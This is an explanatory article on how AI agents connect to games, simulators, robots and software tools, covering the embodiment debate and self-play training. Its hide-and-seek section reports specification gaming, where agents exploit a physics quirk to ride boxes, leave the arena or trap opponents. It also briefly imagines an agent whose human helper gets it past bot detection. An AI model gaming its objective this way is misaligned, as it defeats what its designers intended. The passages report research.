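# Connecting AI systems to virtual worlds, robots and physical tools: effects on capability and risk

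## How a learning system is connected to a world

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a physics simulator, a computer network or a kitchen. Game-playing programs of the 1950s fitted this description, as do today's warehouse robots, programs that run laboratory instruments, and language models that play commercial video games or operate a computer.

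Researchers disagree about what the ability to act adds to a system that can also learn from stored text and images. Some hold that intelligence needs *embodiment*, a physical or simulated body through which an agent senses and changes its surroundings. Others think interaction only makes learning faster, or that only physical skill depends on it. The ability to act also raises safety questions, because a system that can push, buy, send or switch things on can do harm without a person carrying out its suggestions. The effects on both learning and safety depend on how the system is connected to its surroundings.

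### Once round the loop

Suppose someone asks a four-legged robot to bring a ball. The robot's camera delivers an image, which is the observation. The robot's *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. It takes in the image and the request and outputs a command, such as "walk forward at half a metre per second". Motors turn the command into motion, which engineers call *actuation*. The robot is now closer to the ball, so the ball looks larger in the next image, and the cycle repeats. In many kinds of training, the environment also returns a reward, a number that scores what has just happened.

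It is less obvious than it looks where the agent ends. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, puts everything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily on the environment's side. By that rule the robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of the reward, even if the agent has full knowledge of how it works. A body, on this view, is simply the nearest part of the world. (Someone who thinks that intelligence needs a body may well feel that the definition has already decided against them.)

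In *closed-loop* control, a policy uses each new observation to correct its next action, whereas an open-loop command runs to its end whatever happens. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a team gave a robot dog an open-loop command to walk at one metre per second for five seconds. A table stood less than five metres away, and the organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. Bringing a ball back requires closed-loop control throughout. Describing the follow-up trial in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) explain that nudging a beach ball requires noticing that it has gone off course, relating the error to the previous command, and adjusting the next one.

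### States, observations and expected return

The robot never receives the whole situation. The ball may be behind the sofa, and the camera may mistake a green cushion for it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from a robot in an office building that overshoots its turns and sometimes takes a T-junction for an L-junction. They describe its problem as a partially observed decision process, which has these parts:

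- a set of states *S*, where a state includes everything about the present that bears on what happens next, such as the positions of robot and ball;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a transition rule *T(s, a, s′)*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward *R(s, a)*, the immediate reward to expect from action *a* in state *s*;
- a set of observations *Ω*, with a rule *O(s′, a, o)* for the probability of receiving observation *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*;
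- a discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The next state depends only on the present state and action. Observations lack this property, so the agent needs memory. A policy that uses only the latest image will take the same action in every corridor that looks the same.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the agent a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in, and update it after every action and observation. Their example is a row of four squares. The third from the west is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, though a wall at either end can keep it in place. If it does not find the goal after one move, the probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.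 If it still has not found the goal after a second move east, they become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot observed a blank square both times, but it is now probably at the eastern end, because from the square just west of the goal it would most likely have reached the goal.

Few modern systems calculate these probabilities explicitly. *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2024) defines a policy as a function of the whole history of actions and observations, and lets the designer compress that history into a manageable summary. A neural network that takes in the last several video frames uses them as a rough summary of this kind.

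What the agent should maximise is the *expected return*. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, each discounted by how far off it lies:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

"Expected" means averaged over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount can be read as a risk of interruption, because the expected sum is the same as it would be without discounting if the run had a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step.

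A two-step example shows how this works. The ball is either behind the sofa or under the table, with equal probability, and the trial ends when the robot grabs at one of the two places. A successful grab gives a reward of 10 and a failed one gives 0. If the robot grabs at once, its expected return is 0.5 × 10 = 5. It can instead spend the first step looking, for a reward of −1, with a camera that identifies the right place 80% of the time, and grab there on the second step. With γ = 0.9, looking first returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if the grab succeeds and −1 if it fails, so the expected return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.2, which is better than grabbing at once. With γ = 0.5, the expected return from looking first is only −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3, so grabbing at once is better. The two policies have the same expected return at γ = 0.75.

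Looking earned no reward in itself, but it was still worth doing because it improved the next choice. The formalism doesn't need a separate category for such actions. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, every action in general both changes the world and yields information, including walking into a dead end.

### Ways to obtain a policy

*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns observations and rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to higher returns become more likely. The agent needs an environment it can act in many times, a reward that someone can compute, and usually a way to return to the start. Even a choice between two policies in a two-step task can take many trials. Suppose the robot in the ball example doesn't know the probabilities and has to find out by experiment whether looking beats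 grabbing. The expected returns differ by 1.2, but the results of single trials vary widely (10 or 0 for grabbing, 8 or −1 for looking), so it takes roughly a hundred trials of each policy before the difference reaches two standard errors.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Each training example pairs what the camera showed with what the demonstrator did. Training can run without an environment, though someone needs one to record the demonstrations and to test the result. The method can work with little data. *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports that a pretrained robot model learned new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. The weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered, so a small mistake can lead the policy into a situation where it has no example to copy.

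*Pretraining* on stored data has the fewest requirements. A model learns to predict existing text, images or video, and nobody has to supply an environment, a reward or even a record of actions. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) calls such a model "fundamentally disembodied and passive", on the grounds that it has no training in performing actions or in what follows from them. This is slightly overstated, because stored text and video are full of other people's actions and their results. How much a model can learn from them is a large part of the dispute about embodiment. In practice, developers combine all of these methods. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, began as a pretrained Gemini model, then learned from recordings of human players, and finally practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checks for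 success.

### Four interfaces and one ball

An agent interacts with its environment only through the observations it can receive and the actions it can send. Van Roy notes that the same physical scene is mathematically a different environment when viewed through a colour camera than through a monochrome one. Actions vary even more. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of driving, where the actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres or choices of destination, and no single definition is right. Four levels matter most for current systems.

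| Interface | What the system receives | What it can do | What other machinery handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Text, files, images and error messages that programs return | Call functions, write and run programs | Whatever the called program does |
| Keyboard and mouse | Pictures of a screen | Press keys, click, move the pointer | The rules and physics of the game or application |
| High-level robot commands | Camera and depth images, terrain maps, robot status | Stand, go to a position, move at a velocity | Balance and the placing of feet |
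| Motor commands | Joint angles, speeds and loads, acceleration, foot contact | Set targets for every joint | Tracking of the commanded torque |

A language model can control a robot through software tools. Given the instruction "bring me the ball", the model writes a program that fetches a camera image, runs a ball detector and calls the robot's walking function, then reads the program's output. Ilie and colleagues used this approach with a robot dog connected to a laptop running the coding agent Claude Code. A large model can take seconds to produce its next step, which is too slow for steering, so the program it writes has to make the fast corrections. The model can also access anything else the laptop can access, which is much more than the task requires.

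In a game, the agent receives a request along with images of the screen. SIMA 2, for example, receives 720p video frames and can press any of 96 keys, click and move the mouse, but has no access to the game's internal state. To fetch a ball, such an agent would turn the view to centre the ball, hold down the key for walking and press the key for picking up. The game would then attach the ball to the character's hand, so the agent would need to recognise the ball and find its way to it, but not learn how to grip it.

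High-level robot commands look similar from the agent's side. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of the documentation for its four-legged robot Spot, lists commands to sit, stand, move to a position or move at a velocity. It also describes the pictures, depth images and maps of the nearby ground that the robot sends back. The maps mark where the robot cannot step and how far away the nearest obstacle is. An agent would locate the ball in the picture, read its distance from the depth image, send a velocity command, and look again. Spot's own controller keeps the robot upright. The company encourages developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the program controlling it fails.

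At the level of motor commands the request has all but disappeared. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* accepts a desired position, velocity and load (a torque) for each joint, and the robot computes the torque to apply as

torque = k₁ × (desired position − measured position) + k₂ × (desired velocity − measured velocity) + desired load

This is a small closed loop. If k₁ is 100 newton-metres per radian and a motionless joint is 0.05 radians short of its target, the first term adds 5 newton-metres of torque toward the target, and this torque shrinks as the joint gets closer. The company recommends sending new commands 100 to 333 times a second, so a twenty-second walk to the ball takes between 2,000 and about 6,700 messages, none of which refers to the ball. Each message must include an end time to guard against runaway commands.

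An agent can do more with a low-level interface, but it also has far more to learn, including how to keep a robot upright. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* observes that to learn fast, smooth arm movements, an agent must control the motors directly and receive up-to-date readings from the joints. An agent with a high-level interface relies on skills that engineers or earlier training have already built into the machine. Saying that a language model "controls a robot" therefore means little without specifying which commands it sends. Developers also layer high-level control on top of low-level control. The Gemini Robotics Team describes both a model that steers robots by writing code and a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs the robot's actions directly.

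### Physical and virtual trials

The most obvious difference between a simulator and a robot is how much experience each supplies. In a day, 1,000 copies of a simulator, each running at ten times real speed, produce 1,000 × 10 × 24 = 240,000 hours of experience, or a little over 27 years. A robot that never stops produces 24 hours, so the ratio is 10,000 to 1. Real robots have to stop to recharge and to have objects put back in place. If that takes half the day, the ratio doubles to 20,000 to 1.

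Resets get too little attention. A program can restore a saved state instantly and as often as needed, but in a room someone has to pick up the ball and put it back, never in quite the same spot. At a minute per trial, including the reset, the two hundred or so trials that settled whether to look or grab would take a robot and its attendant about three and a half hours. The simulators, running side by side, could do them in six seconds. Each additional physical trial also requires paid labor, drains the battery and wears the robot, whereas a simulated one takes only a little computing time. More robots would help, but each has to be bought and maintained, and no two are exactly alike.

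Every physical trial includes noise and delay. Wheels slip, cameras blur, and by the time a command takes effect, the image it was based on is out of date. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres between corrections if it corrects itself every half second, and 3 millimetres if it does so 333 times a second. Engineers can add noise and delay to a simulator, but they have to know how much to add, and how informative the quarter of a million hours above are depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world.

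An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is bad by trying it. In a simulator, a fall requires only a reset, but on hardware it may break the robot's leg or injure someone's foot. Stopping a physical robot can also cause damage, whereas a simulator can be paused safely. Spot's software stop cuts motor power when a supervising program fails to check in. Boston Dynamics warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop, so it recommends settling the robot on the ground first.

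Some virtual worlds lack these advantages. A commercial game may run only at its ordinary speed. An agent that uses software tools on a live computer network can't speed the network up tenfold or restore it from a saved state after each attempt, and a payment or message it has sent may be as hard to undo as physical damage.

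## Does intelligence need a body? The arguments

Someone who says that intelligence needs a body may mean any of several things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing. The dispute is mostly about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and reason across roughly the range of tasks that people can. Four claims are worth keeping apart:

- *The body claim*: general intelligence requires a physical body. A generally intelligent system without one would refute this.
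- *The interaction claim*: general intelligence requires an environment to act in, but a virtual one will do. The counterexample would be a system that had learned only from stored data and still coped with unfamiliar environments as well as a person does.
- *The speed claim*: interaction makes learning faster or cheaper, though enough stored data could replace it. This would be false if two otherwise identical learners, one acting and one only watching, needed the same amount of experience to become equally good.
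- *The skill claim*: only physical skill, such as walking or tying a knot, requires interaction. One could attack it from either side, with a robot that learned to tie knots purely by watching, or with an abstract ability that no system could acquire without acting.

The body claim has few committed defenders. Its clearest recent statement is *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023), which argues that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment, though it counts virtual environments as embodiment. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defends something close to the interaction claim for abilities beyond the human level. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defends the interaction claim for intelligence of any kind, and also accepts the speed claim for knowledge of the physical world. *Embodied Intelligence*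 (2025), a review of the field, calls the approach "one of the most viable pathways" to AGI, a weaker claim than calling it necessary. The skill claim fits the view that language models alone will reach AGI and that gripping and balance are a separate engineering problem.

### The dictionary problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have any meaning beyond what people read into them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one unknown character and finds more unknown characters, but never reaches the things they stand for. This is the *symbol grounding problem*, and Harnad thought that any program that only manipulates symbols by rule had it.

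Harnad's argument about symbol grounding grew out of John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a man who knows no Chinese produces correct Chinese answers by following instructions. As Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle's criticism covered neural networks as well as symbolic AI, whereas Harnad's covered only symbolic AI, and Harnad thought the problem could be solved. In his proposed solution, a neural network learns from sensory input to recognise horses and stripes, which connects the words "horse" and "stripes" to things in the world. "Zebra" can then be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description. Most words can get their meaning from other words in this way, provided that some are connected directly to things in the world.

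Nothing in that sketch obviously requires a body. The learner needs senses and feedback on whether it has named things correctly, which a large collection of labelled photographs could provide. So even if Harnad was right, his argument supports a weaker claim than that intelligence needs a body. It poses a bigger problem for a model that has only read text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) maintains that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols, and *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several authors extend the problem to representations that aren't symbolic.

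Ma and Narayanan describe this as the most commonly accepted view, but also list dissenters. Mollo and Millière think the internal states of a text-only model can refer to things beyond language. Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models develop internal representations of space and time. A simple calculation on these representations can recover where places are and when events happened.

Text could give a model enough information to map places it has never seen. Suppose a model reads thousands of sentences giving the distances between towns. Enough of these distances fix the layout of all the towns, except that the map might be rotated or mirrored. The model still couldn't work out from the sentences which dot is the town outside the window. Checking the positions of three towns that don't lie in a line would settle that, along with the map's rotation and mirroring. People who press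 the grounding problem emphasise that this link to the world is missing, while their opponents reply that only a few such links are needed. The opponents seem to have the stronger case about what a system can do, particularly now that models also learn from images and video. Whether such a system means anything by its words is a separate question, which behaviour alone may never answer.

### Insects, blocks and a preschool

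Rodney Brooks came to embodiment as an engineer who built walking robots modelled on insects. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he criticised AI researchers for assuming that perception would supply a tidy model of the world, then working on planning inside that model. He thought most behaviour involves no such model. A robot that can look at an obstacle again doesn't have to store a description of it. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of his ideas, records the charge that he wanted no representation at all, which he later took pains to answer.

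Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, named situatedness and embodiment as the two cornerstones of the new approach. Roughly, a situated system deals directly with its surroundings, and an embodied one does so through a physical body. Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, in effect kept situatedness but dropped embodiment. Etzioni proposed "softbots", programs that act in real operating systems and databases. A softbot working in UNIX has to plan without knowing the full state of the machine and act while it is still planning, but it needs no physical body and is cheap to experiment with. Etzioni considered the difficulties of perception and mobility "thorny but peripheral", whereas Brooks considered them central. Today's coding agents are essentially softbots, and they support Etzioni's position at least on what researchers can study without a robot.

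Both sides cite the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) made the observation now known as *Moravec's paradox*, that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His essay *The Universal Robot* describes the shock of the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

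Tan and Jaiswal draw a natural lesson from the paradox, that the bodily part of intelligence is the hard part and research should focus on it. But the paradox shows just as clearly that a machine can do a good deal of reasoning without the bodily part. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, compared calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are easier to make in a shallow pan. If he is right, the paradox is better evidence for the skill claim than for the body claim. Conversation comes to people about as easily as walking does, and computers were hopeless at it for decades, but they then learned it from text. So the need for a body isn't always what makes a task easy for humans and hard for machines.

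*AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) describes virtual worlds, modelled loosely on preschools, where an early AI would learn and take tests before moving on to more advanced schooling. The proposal draws on a theory from developmental psychology that a mind first acquires basic competence by dealing with objects and other people, and builds its later learning on that. The theory concerns human-like AI, and either a physical robot or a virtual body would be enough. Goertzel accepted that a system taught purely through text might need quite different tests.

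GPT-4 did well on the American law school admission test and the bar exam, as Tan and Jaiswal mention, without first learning physical tasks such as stacking blocks. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that preschool is a *necessary* first stage, though it may still be an efficient one. Preschool also remains attractive as a test, because a model may have seen the answers to a written exam, whereas testers can always create a new problem by rearranging the furniture in a virtual room.

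### The case for experience since language models

Tan and Jaiswal's most interesting argument is that a sentence gives one interpretation of reality and leaves out the conditions that make it true. Whether a guest can eat the banana on the table depends on whose banana it is, whether it is made of wax, whether the meal has begun and whether the guest has an allergy. Even if only ripeness is in question, they say, any explanation must ultimately depend on other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm, and so on embodiment. This seems right, but it shows only that somebody needed a body. Most people who know that death cap mushrooms are deadly have never eaten one.

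Their other argument is about proof. There is no agreed test for AGI, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, Google DeepMind, 2026) still reports a lack of empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. Recognition therefore depends on persuading people, and Tan and Jaiswal think most discerning researchers will hold out until a robot has coped with live, uncontrolled situations for an extended period. They may be right, but the evidence that would convince observers that a system has an ability is different from what the system needs to have it. For example, a person with complete paralysis would fail the robot's test without being any less intelligent.

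*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) argues that language models are too static, since they stop changing when training ends and have nothing at stake in whether their output is true. It calls for agents that act, observe the results and keep revising what they know. It cites a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten's movements drove the apparatus while the other rode along, so both saw much the same things, but only the active one developed normally. Held and Hein tested visually guided behaviour, such as stretching out a paw before reaching a surface, so the result is good evidence that physical skill needs interaction but rather weak evidence about reasoning.

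Paolo and colleagues also define embodiment very broadly. They count anything that perceives, influences and learns from its environment, including a router that adapts to traffic in a telecommunications network. They rate social media recommendation systems as closer to embodiment than language models are. (They also expect embodied systems to be easier to align with human values, which is a separate question.) Under this definition, a call for embodied AI is a call for AI that interacts with its environment, with or without a physical body.

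Silver and Sutton, both prominent in reinforcement learning, emphasize experience, the data that an agent generates by acting. They never make a body a requirement, and an agent can gain experience in software. They argue that imitating people is unlikely to take a system far beyond people in many important fields. The stock of useful human data is running out, and it doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. Human approval is also a limited reward if the person judges an action before seeing its results. For example, someone who approves a cake recipe after reading it gives poorer feedback than someone who has eaten the cake.

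Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a problem for the skill claim, because interaction evidently helped a great deal in mathematics, which involves almost no physical skill. It doesn't quite refute the claim, since interaction could help in mathematics without being indispensable there.

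Silver and Sutton add a historical argument. A system that had learned to reason from the human thought of 300 years ago would treat physical problems in Newtonian terms, and without contact with the world it could not find out what was wrong with them. Physics moved past Newton because people ran experiments, but a student can learn quantum mechanics from a textbook without running any. Science therefore needs someone or something to interact with the world, but it remains open how much of this each intelligent system must do for itself.

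### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan try to show directly that a body is unnecessary. They define *grounding* as the assignment of consistent, causal values to symbols, based on things that exist outside the symbols, and embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality, and the capacity to learn from experience.
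2. Motivation requires the agent to rank some states above others. Symbols alone supply no ranking, so it has to come from something outside them, which need not be physical.
3. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.
4. Understanding causality requires the agent to act and to observe what changes, in an environment with consistent rules. A digital environment can have such rules.
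5. Learning from experience requires a way to value states and a way to reach better ones. Programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error had both.
6. Therefore intelligence requires grounding and does not require a body.

The conclusion that intelligence needs grounding but not a body combines two claims that need different support. A body is unnecessary if the four properties suffice for intelligence and some bodiless agent could have them all. Showing that grounding is necessary requires showing that at least one of the properties that depend on it is necessary for intelligence, which a list of sufficient conditions can't establish. Ma and Narayanan answer that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five published definitions of intelligence they examine. This is plausible, though five definitions is a small sample.

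The argument's first premise is its weakest. A program that learned chess by trial and error has a goal, makes predictions, has learned which moves lead to which positions, and improves with experience. It is therefore intelligent under the first premise, although it can only play chess. The obvious fix is to require the four properties across a wide range of environments, as one of the five definitions does. But that raises the question of whether the range must include physical environments such as kitchens and building sites. Ma and Narayanan say in effect that it need not, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, and an agent that exists only online has no use for physical intuition. A defender of the body claim will reply that *general* intelligence was supposed to include the physical world, and that this definition leaves it out. The argument still supports the narrower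 but important conclusion that nothing in its account of intelligence prevents a bodiless agent from doing any work a person can do through a computer.

Ma and Narayanan illustrate this with an imaginary language model agent that must earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It looks for work online, sells code fixes and small programs, compares the returns and expands whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past bot detection, but contributes no ideas. The agent's reliance on a human body is a weaker objection than it may seem, since by Sutton and Barto's rule even a robot's own motors belong to its environment, and the helper is only a more distant part of it. The bigger problem is that Ma and Narayanan assume an optimal implementation and then say that it would match the human's capability, so the example assumes the success it was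 meant to make credible.

Another objection is that digital signals carry too little information. On this view, much of what people know is *tacit*, meaning that it comes from physical experience and can't be put into words. Ma and Narayanan answer with the sampling theorem, under which discrete samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if they are taken at more than twice its highest frequency. Sound that goes up to 20,000 cycles a second, for instance, needs just over 40,000 samples a second. The theorem shows that a digital format can hold such a signal, but not that anybody has recorded the right one. Almost nobody, for example, has recorded the pressure on their fingertips while tying a knot. Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, although programs have learned something about gravity from images alone.

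### What progress without bodies counts against

The body claim is that a bodiless system must lack something, so each new ability such a system acquires is evidence against the claim. In 2023 Tan and Jaiswal could point to invented facts and poor common sense. By 2026 Ma and Narayanan could cite a result showing that language models had passed the Turing test, which asks whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. Scores were also rising steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. None of this is decisive while people disagree about what general intelligence is, but having to keep finding new examples weakens the case of those who support the claim.

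Current language models have no bodies, but they have had a great deal of interaction, so the same progress does not count against the interaction claim. As Silver and Sutton point out, developers increasingly improve these models by reinforcement learning, and in coding the model runs a program and observes what happens.

The speed claim is unaffected, because it compares two ways of learning, and the success of one doesn't show which needs less data. A child who hears 30,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million in ten years. A model that reads ten trillion words has read about 90,000 times as many. The gap seems to favor the child's way of learning, but it can't isolate the effect of acting, because the child has also been looking and touching all that time and began with whatever evolution provides. Isolating that effect would require training matched learners, with and without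 interaction, and measuring how much data each one needed.

Defenders of embodiment have a good reply, and Paolo and colleagues supply most of it. They suggest that a language model could give an embodied agent what innate knowledge gives a newborn animal, a rich starting point that experience then corrects and extends. This view is consistent with language models' success, because text records what generations of people with bodies learned. Failures should appear where nobody has recorded the answer, or where conditions keep changing after training. The argument supports the need for interaction, and for physical experience in physical tasks, but gives no reason to think that mathematics requires a body. It also makes the falsifiable prediction that robots trained mainly on text and video, with very little physical practice, should handle unfamiliar objects badly.

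## Learning by playing against other agents

An agent that learns by trial and error needs tasks of the right difficulty, and somebody usually has to build them, as SIMA 2's developers did. Playing against an opponent can replace much of that work. The rules of the game determine who has won, and if the opponent is learning too, the task gets harder as the agent gets better.

*Self-play* trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. It repeats four steps:

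1. Pick an opponent from a store of saved policies (in the simplest version, always the newest one).
2. Play a batch of games, recording what each side observed and did, and who won.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with the result of each game as the reward.
4. Save a copy of the updated policy in the store.

An evenly matched opponent is useful because reinforcement learning relies on differences between results. If the agent loses every game in a batch, the results don't show which moves were better. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the variance of the result is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. The variance is 1 when p = 0.5, but only about 0.04 when the agent wins one game in a hundred.

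In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly matched a language model stays with its opponent during training. At three points in its training, a model that played against itself won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier. A second model, which trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won no games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. At first it had only losses to learn from, and later it could exploit the weaknesses of an opponent that didn't change. An even score doesn't prove that a model is improving, though, because two copies that have stopped learning will also be evenly matched.

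An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of increasingly hard tasks that arises because the other agents are learning too. Plain self-play produces one only in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a robot learning to stack blocks has no such opponent. *It Takes Four to Tango* (Du, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) describes a way around this. One agent, Alice, moves the world into some state, and a second agent, Bob, has to reach the same state. Alice earns a reward when Bob fails. Every task is possible because Alice has just done it, but Alice can only set tasks that it has already discovered how to do.

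Du and colleagues therefore add two programs that propose goals, one for each student. Each program's reward is its own student's score minus the other student's. If Alice scores 0.9 on a goal and Bob scores 0.4, the reward for Alice's program is 0.5. The reward is close to zero when both students succeed or both fail. In simulated navigation, walking and object-handling tasks, students trained this way did better on unfamiliar goals than students trained by the comparison methods.

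### Why the newest opponent is not enough

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only against its newest version. If that version always plays rock, the agent learns to play paper, then scissors, and after three updates it plays rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so the agent appears to improve with every update, even though it is cycling through the same three strategies.

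Training against the whole store of earlier versions fixes this. Each new version plays the best reply to an opponent drawn at random from the store, and keeps its predecessor's move if two replies are equally good. If the first version plays rock, the next three play paper, the next six scissors and the next nine rock. Of the first 136 versions, 55 play rock, 36 paper and 45 scissors. The best reply to a random draw from these is paper, which beats 55 of them and loses to 45, an advantage of 10 in 136, or about 7%. With 10,000 versions the advantage falls below 1%. The newest version is still easy to beat, because it always plays the same move, but the mixture of all versions becomes hard to beat as it gets closer to playing each move a third of the time.

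Real games are messier, but a policy can also forget how to beat an old strategy once its opponents stop using it. Developers guard against this by including old versions of the policy among its opponents, or by training a *league*, which is a population of policies with different roles.

### AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network estimated which moves were worth considering and who was likely to win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead, and training then moved the network's move estimates closer to the search results. For chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero always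 practised against its newest network, so cycling, in which an agent learns to beat new strategies but forgets how to beat old ones, evidently wasn't a serious obstacle in chess, shogi or Go.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five see only part of the map. It trained for ten months, playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game. About a fifth of its games were against earlier versions of itself, to guard against forgetting. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. These games used only 17 of the more than 100 characters in Dota 2.

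In the war game StarCraft II, many strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then trained in a league for 44 days. Its main agents played against one another and against saved versions of many players. Other agents, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter that found one was added to the saved players, and the main agents had to learn to beat it. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official servers.

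### Hide-and-seek

None of those games requires much understanding of physical objects. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tried self-play in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. An agent can move, grip the nearest object and lock an object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see other agents and objects only if they are within a cone ahead and nothing blocks the view.

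A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. At each step after that, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the play area receives −10. Agents get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games the hiders had learned to push boxes together and lock them into a shelter. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Within a further 10 million, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. Baker and colleagues expected that to be the last stage. But by 380 million games the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp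 to climb onto the box and riding it across the arena to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes they weren't using.

Seekers could ride boxes because an agent's move command applied a force to it even when it wasn't touching the ground. An agent standing on a box and gripping it could therefore push itself and the box along. Some hiders also ran out of the arena behind boxes they carried as shields. These are cases of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

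In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect scattered food from the seekers. During the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food.

The six stages also depended on the experimental setup. With one agent on each side and no walls, only two stages appeared. With small training batches, the runs never converged. During training, a second network that predicted future rewards could see the entire arena. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agents could see, the agents never learned to defend against ramps within the same computing budget.

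### What the hiders and seekers had learned

An agent that locks ramps may have learned only a routine that works in this arena, without understanding tools. To test this, Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and let them continue learning. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had earlier been rewarded for reaching rarely visited situations, a form of artificial curiosity.

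| Task | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went left and right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
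| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

The last row is the most telling because the hiders had practised building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet this gave them no head start when they had to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused separately.

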